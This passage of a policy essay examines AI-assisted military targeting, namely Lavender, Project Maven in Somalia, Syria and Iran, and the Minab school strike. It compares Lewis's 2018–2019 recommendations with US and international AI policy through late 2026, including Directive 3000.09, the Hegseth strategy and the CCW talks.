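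This warning has held up better than anything else in his treatment of the four fears. According to Airwars, an Israeli program called Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check that Lewis thought essential was missing, much as in signature strikes, though these strikes did not strictly fit that term because Lavender was supposed to pick out members of a known organisation.

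Linking programs together can also add to their opacity. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that militaries link several kinds of algorithm, each with its own flaws, so one's errors feed into the next. An officer at the end of such a chain may see a recommendation that looks certain and have no practical way to trace how it was produced.

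### Project Maven in Somalia and Syria

The most ambitious attempt to measure the effect of AI on civilian deaths is Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (18 November 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars. It compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, a date that comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

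| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly two-thirds of the increase came from the larger number of strikes and the rest from more deaths per strike, whereas in the invented example deaths per strike fell.

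The comparison doesn't show that Maven caused either change. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be hurt (The Intercept, 2020). Officers lower in the chain of command could then also approve strikes. The comparison can't separate the effects of these rule changes from Maven's, and its "before" period already includes about nine months under the looser rules. The Department of Defense rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which, according to the investigation itself, makes AI's role in civilian harm almost impossible to establish.

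The death counts are also uncertain. A December 2025 version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* put civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only reports that Airwars rated as fair or that US forces had confirmed. US forces had confirmed 5 deaths. The new analysis has a higher minimum, 104, for only four of those years, so it must use different rules or revised records.

Shabibi's safer conclusion is that no evidence shows that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no figures in the remarks that Bot Mutiny reproduces. According to Manson's book, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Those numbers may not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers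 had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

A strike in Syria shows more clearly how such a system can contribute to a death. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim and never released the results of a second review.

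If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people then mistook the men inside for fighters. This would be the kind of misidentification Lewis had catalogued in Afghanistan, except that people might not have noticed the car without Maven. Better detection gives a force more chances to make this mistake unless the force also gets better at finding out who people are.

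### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International analysed satellite images showing that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

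An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, according to the commentator Brian Hudson. The Department of Defense had not published a final conclusion by July. Hudson also reported that Maven had supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Maven therefore probably played some part in planning this strike, but it doesn't follow that it chose the school or misidentified the building. Just Security noted in April that it was still unclear how much AI had contributed.

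Democrats in Congress rightly asked the department whether Maven identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human verified it, as quoted in TechFinitive's *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools". Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* also reports his assurance that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, which answers neither question about Minab.

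The history of the wall suggests that someone may have relied on old information in which the building still belonged to the base, though nobody has established this publicly. If so, the failure was in data and verification, as Lewis predicted, and could have happened with or without AI. Speed would still matter, because a planner with an hour for each target has a better chance of noticing a playground.

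### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026, witnesses discussed this problem before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. In June, more than 200 rights groups and advocates had gone further. According to CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare*, they called for an immediate halt to AI in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack, and denied that a "human in the loop" could prevent the harm.

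Some retired commanders would set a different limit on military AI. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it.

That line is hard to maintain at high speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then ran the agency in charge of Maven, said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If a team of 20 divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

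The critics have come to agree with Lewis that last-moment approval is a weak safeguard. But his remedy was careful intelligence work and planning beforehand, and Whitworth's main boast about Maven was that a team of about 20 had outperformed the 2,000 people who did that work for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Armed forces are using AI to save labour at the stages where Lewis expected human control to be strongest.

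## Lewis's recommendations compared with military AI policy up to 2026

Lewis ended his 2018 report with eight recommendations. In them, he mostly asks people to consider or discuss a risk and rarely asks for anything an outsider could check, so a government can appear to follow his advice without changing much.

He addressed three of them to countries considering the use of AI and autonomy in war:

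1. Armed forces should address the risk factors that affect safety, in operations, in the way they build their institutions, and in law and policy. This should make them more effective as well as safer.
2. National policies should address the risk that AI makes targeting decisions more opaque, as in signature strikes.
3. States should also look for ways to use AI and autonomy to improve the conduct of war.

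The other five concern public and international debate:

1. Separate general AI from narrow AI, because their risks and timelines differ.
2. Hold deliberate, inclusive debates in which people support their arguments with reason and evidence.
3. Discuss the risk of opaque targeting decisions and how to avoid it.
4. In international forums, use the report's risk factors to frame talks on safety.
5. Consider how AI and autonomy could improve the conduct of war.

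Lewis did not single out the US Department of Defense in any of these recommendations, and he did not ask for a new treaty. His more concrete proposals, such as new test methods, are in the body of the report.

The 2019 paper for the US Navy is more practical. Lewis made six recommendations there:

1. Convene a board to examine AI's uses, benefits and risks and to challenge assumptions about future wars.
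2. Run regular experiments with new ways of operating, including teams of people and machines.
3. Use the results to refine those ways of operating, for safety as well as effectiveness.
4. Assess the experiments rigorously.
5. Work with universities and companies on bias, unpredictability and cyber security.
6. Designate "a point of responsibility" and manage the risks of AI deliberately.

In his sixth recommendation, Lewis suggested that a single "proponent" for AI safety might be useful. His wording would allow this to be an office or a committee, not only a named safety chief.

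### Eight themes

Between 2020 and 2024 the US government adopted many policies that resemble Lewis's advice. In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles that require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It published a plan to reduce civilian harm in August 2022 and reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments that more than 50 states endorsed.

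Governments seldom say whose advice they took, and many other people were recommending similar things, so the table shows resemblance and not influence.

| Theme | What Lewis asked for | Adopted by 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | New methods for systems that learn or behave unpredictably | Directive: retest a weapon when its operating state changes. Declaration: test throughout a system's life | Directive under revision since June; a much smaller testing office; a presidential order for standard test methods |
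| Training and trust | Practice with real systems, and "appropriate trust" | Declaration: train users to know a system's limits and avoid over-reliance | Presidential order for an AI curriculum |
| AI that supports targeting | A policy on its role, with safety measures | White House limits on AI casualty estimates (2024) | Rescinded in June |
| Opacity of targeting | National policies that consider and address the risk | "Traceable" principle: methods that people can audit | Principle still applied to weapons in March |
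| Legal review | Review of each weapon for its intended use | Existing US practice; also in the Declaration | Continues for weapons; software that only suggests targets may fall outside it |
| Assessment of civilian harm | Repeated studies of real incidents | 2022 plan, a new centre and a 2023 policy | Department moved to close the centre in 2025 |
| AI to protect civilians | A deliberate search for such uses | Declaration: states should consider them | Named as a benefit in June, with no public programme |
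| International talks | Discussion of operations, institutions and law | CCW guiding principles (2019); Declaration | Decision in November to draft rules on autonomous weapons |

The Declaration has no expiry date and creates no legal duty, so a government can disregard it without formally withdrawing.

### Directive 3000.09

Several safeguards Lewis wanted predated his report. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already had separate enclosures on testing and on the review of autonomous weapons, though it did not ban such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the department reissued the directive, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. Anyone who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify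 for an exemption.

The 2023 version mainly made that review easier to carry out. It added a flowchart and a working group to manage the process but, according to Breaking Defense (2023), no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged some improvements in design constraints and review requirements, but objected that officials could still waive certain reviews and that key terms remained ambiguous. Outsiders also had little way to tell whether the process ever stopped a weapon. DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked the department how it was carrying out the reviews but got no answer.

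The testing rule comes closest to what Lewis wanted. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a weapon whose operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, must be tested again. A weapon that cannot stay within the time and area its commander intended must break off the attack or ask an operator for further input. The retesting rule doesn't provide the new methods that Lewis thought learning systems would need.

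The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that in 2016 US diplomats described this phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the setting. Lewis would probably agree with that reasoning. But one of the article's examples raises a problem for relying on human control before the weapon fires. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the commander's original choice of target still allows the drones to hunt for single tanks in the area.

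Policy can also be the only thing that keeps a weapon from acting alone. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators must approve each attack. This supports Lewis's view that rules and procedures are a real form of control. But a commander or minister could remove that control by changing the procedure, without altering the drone.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July and was due by the end of September at the latest. The 2023 text applies until a new one replaces it.

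### Policy on AI that helps to choose targets

Lewis was right in 2018 that policy neglected AI that supports the use of force. Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, and a program that recommends a building to an officer as a target is not obviously a weapon. Just Security found it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that analyse incoming data and propose courses of action to a commander.

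The US government partly filled this gap in October 2024, when the Biden administration published a framework alongside its *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The framework required national security agencies to test an AI system rigorously before using it to estimate civilian casualties from a planned strike or to check for noncombatants. Trained staff also had to exercise judgment and accept responsibility for the result. This was close to the independent verification Lewis had called for, though it covered only part of the targeting process.

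Trump's June memorandum rescinded the 2024 one "and associated guidance". It ordered a replacement policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, and a classified annex. Its public text has a section on accountability, but that section holds commanders accountable for duties concerning Americans' free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and would not help an Iraqi or Iranian family find out why a missile hit their home.

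The US military may also have revised its targeting doctrine, according to Western reports relayed by the Chinese-language service of Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet and a weak source on this subject. Under current rules people initiate actions, but the new text reportedly describes a possible shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. If this is accurate, an officer who now approves strikes might later only supervise them.

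### Studying and preventing civilian harm

The 2022 civilian harm plan was the policy most like Lewis's work in Afghanistan. It created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons from real incidents and share them across the armed forces. In December 2023, the Defense Department issued a new policy that extended the effort to all its branches. Myers (2023), in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*, described the policy as "marching orders" for the entire department.

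In early 2025, US news organisations reported that the department was preparing to close the centre and the Pentagon office that handled civilian harm policy. Congress had written the centre into law, so Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth could not abolish it alone, but it could still be left with hardly any staff or influence. In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the office that oversees operational testing to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. These cuts weakened two of the safeguards Lewis relied on most, just as the department was buying much more AI.

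Lewis's other request, that states use AI to protect civilians, has had less effect than his warnings. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on CNA's analysis of several thousand incidents and suggested four tools to start with:

- An alert when additional people appear near a target while the crew is concentrating on it.
- A comparison of new images with those behind the original estimate of civilian harm, to catch details such as extra cars beside a building.
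- A warning that the vehicle a crew is following is no longer the one it started with.
- Recognition of protective symbols such as the red cross, which the Australian armed forces had already tried in the field.

These are modest uses of existing techniques, and each addresses a mistake that forces have made. The second might have drawn attention to the wall at Minab if old information caused that strike. Lewis and Ilachinski also examined a drone strike in Kabul and concluded that several of their proposed tools could have helped. But analysts who know how a strike went wrong can fairly easily think of an alert that would have prevented it. Only a trial can show how often that alert would sound for no reason, and crews soon learn to ignore an alert that gives false alarms.

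Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed forces seeking equipment to reduce civilian harm. Precision weapons can reduce it, but forces bought them to hit military targets more effectively, and they don't help when forces mistake a civilian for a combatant. Trump's memorandum likewise orders no public programme to pursue precise operations "that minimize harm to civilians", though it lists them among the benefits of AI.

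Lewis gave a legal reason to take such tools seriously in 2018. If data showed that an AI system put civilians at less risk than soldiers did in a given setting, the duty to take feasible precautions could arguably require a state to use it. Supporters of rapid adoption could make the same argument, but they would first have to meet Lewis's condition by comparing casualty records.

### The case for speed

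The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and it issued its current AI strategy under that name. The Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future and in which "speed wins". It argues that commercial models improve so fast that soldiers should not have to work with ones that are months old. Hegseth, who issued the strategy on 9 January, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

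He wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board may be able to waive its testing rules.

The strategy also relies on learning from soldiers' use of new tools. Hegseth would give soldiers the tools early, collect their feedback within days, and update the software faster than an enemy can adapt. This approach has merit because no test range fully reproduces a war, and Lewis himself had urged the Navy to experiment constantly. But Lewis wanted those experiments to examine safety, whereas Hegseth would measure success by the speed of deployment, the length of each cycle, how much people use a system, and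 its effect on the mission. He does not measure civilian harm, so a program could score well even if its mistakes killed people.

The Biden administration also believed the United States was in a race, and its 2024 memorandum warned that the country could lose ground to competitors unless it acted with "responsible speed". Trump's June memorandum still calls for reliable and controllable AI, standard methods of evaluation within 120 days, and a training curriculum. But officials will sometimes have to choose between testing thoroughly and meeting a 30-day deadline, and Hegseth has told them to accept the risks of moving quickly.

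Hegseth went further on 30 September, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to deal with a procurement system that was not keeping up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). An internal Pentagon memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), which is due to begin work by October 2027.

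Some in the Defense Department were already arguing in 2019 that safety would slow it down. Lewis responded with the example of US special operations forces in Afghanistan, which had re-examined their targeting because of concern over civilian casualties. They then harmed civilians at a lower rate and succeeded in more of their missions, because the same weaknesses had been causing both civilian harm and failed missions, as when a team raids the wrong house.

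This is a good reason to doubt that safety and effectiveness always conflict, but Lewis gave no figures for either improvement. The example also addresses only part of Hegseth's argument. Hegseth is concerned about what the military loses while it waits for a new system to pass its tests, whereas those units were correcting procedures as they fought, with equipment they already had.

Lewis also had a partial answer to that, which is that forces can learn a good deal before a technology arrives. The German army worked out its tank tactics with ordinary vehicles before it had tanks, and the US Marine Corps began developing helicopter tactics with a squadron that had no helicopters. Learning in advance is harder with AI models that change every few months, since the next one may fail in ways the last one did not.

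The department could gather evidence to settle much of this. Its commands receive new systems at different times, so analysts could compare units that get a tool immediately with units that get it after full testing, during the same months and under the same rules of engagement. The Somalia figures on Maven don't allow this comparison because the rules changed at about the same time. Analysts would need to know which strikes used AI and count successful missions, the force's own losses and total civilian harm.

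Hegseth's case would be stronger if the early units won more and lost fewer people without harming more civilians, or if troops had died because a tool they needed was still in testing. Lewis would be right if the later units did about as well with fewer mistaken attacks, or if tests regularly caught faults that would have led to such attacks. Exercises between forces with older and newer models could show how much advantage a lead of a few months gives. The department has cut the offices that study testing and civilian harm, which makes it harder to find out whether its strategy works.

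### Proposals in Congress

Some senators have tried to limit military AI by law. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but this approval does not make them law.

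One advantage of a statute over the department's own policies is that Hegseth's board could not waive it. But a rule about who has final authority would not by itself give that person better information or more time. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the Senate's efforts but found that important gaps in civilian protection remained.

### The decision in Geneva

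On 21 November 2026, states at the CCW agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text. States left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The United Nations had hoped for a finished treaty by 2026.

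Those terms do not settle what kind of human control the rules will require, but earlier CCW texts support Lewis's wide view. In 2019 the member states adopted 11 guiding principles, which keep humans responsible throughout a weapon's life and call for risk assessment during design, development, testing and deployment. The experts had agreed on most of the principles at the end of August 2018, about a week after CNA cleared Lewis's report for release, so the report is very unlikely to have been their source. The experts' 2025 draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could include limits on where, when and against what a weapon operates, as well as approval of each attack.

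The rules will be much narrower than Lewis wanted. They will cover weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but the AI systems that have drawn the most scrutiny in Gaza and Iran suggest targets to people. States could agree to test and restrict an autonomous drone without regulating the software its operators used to decide where to send it.
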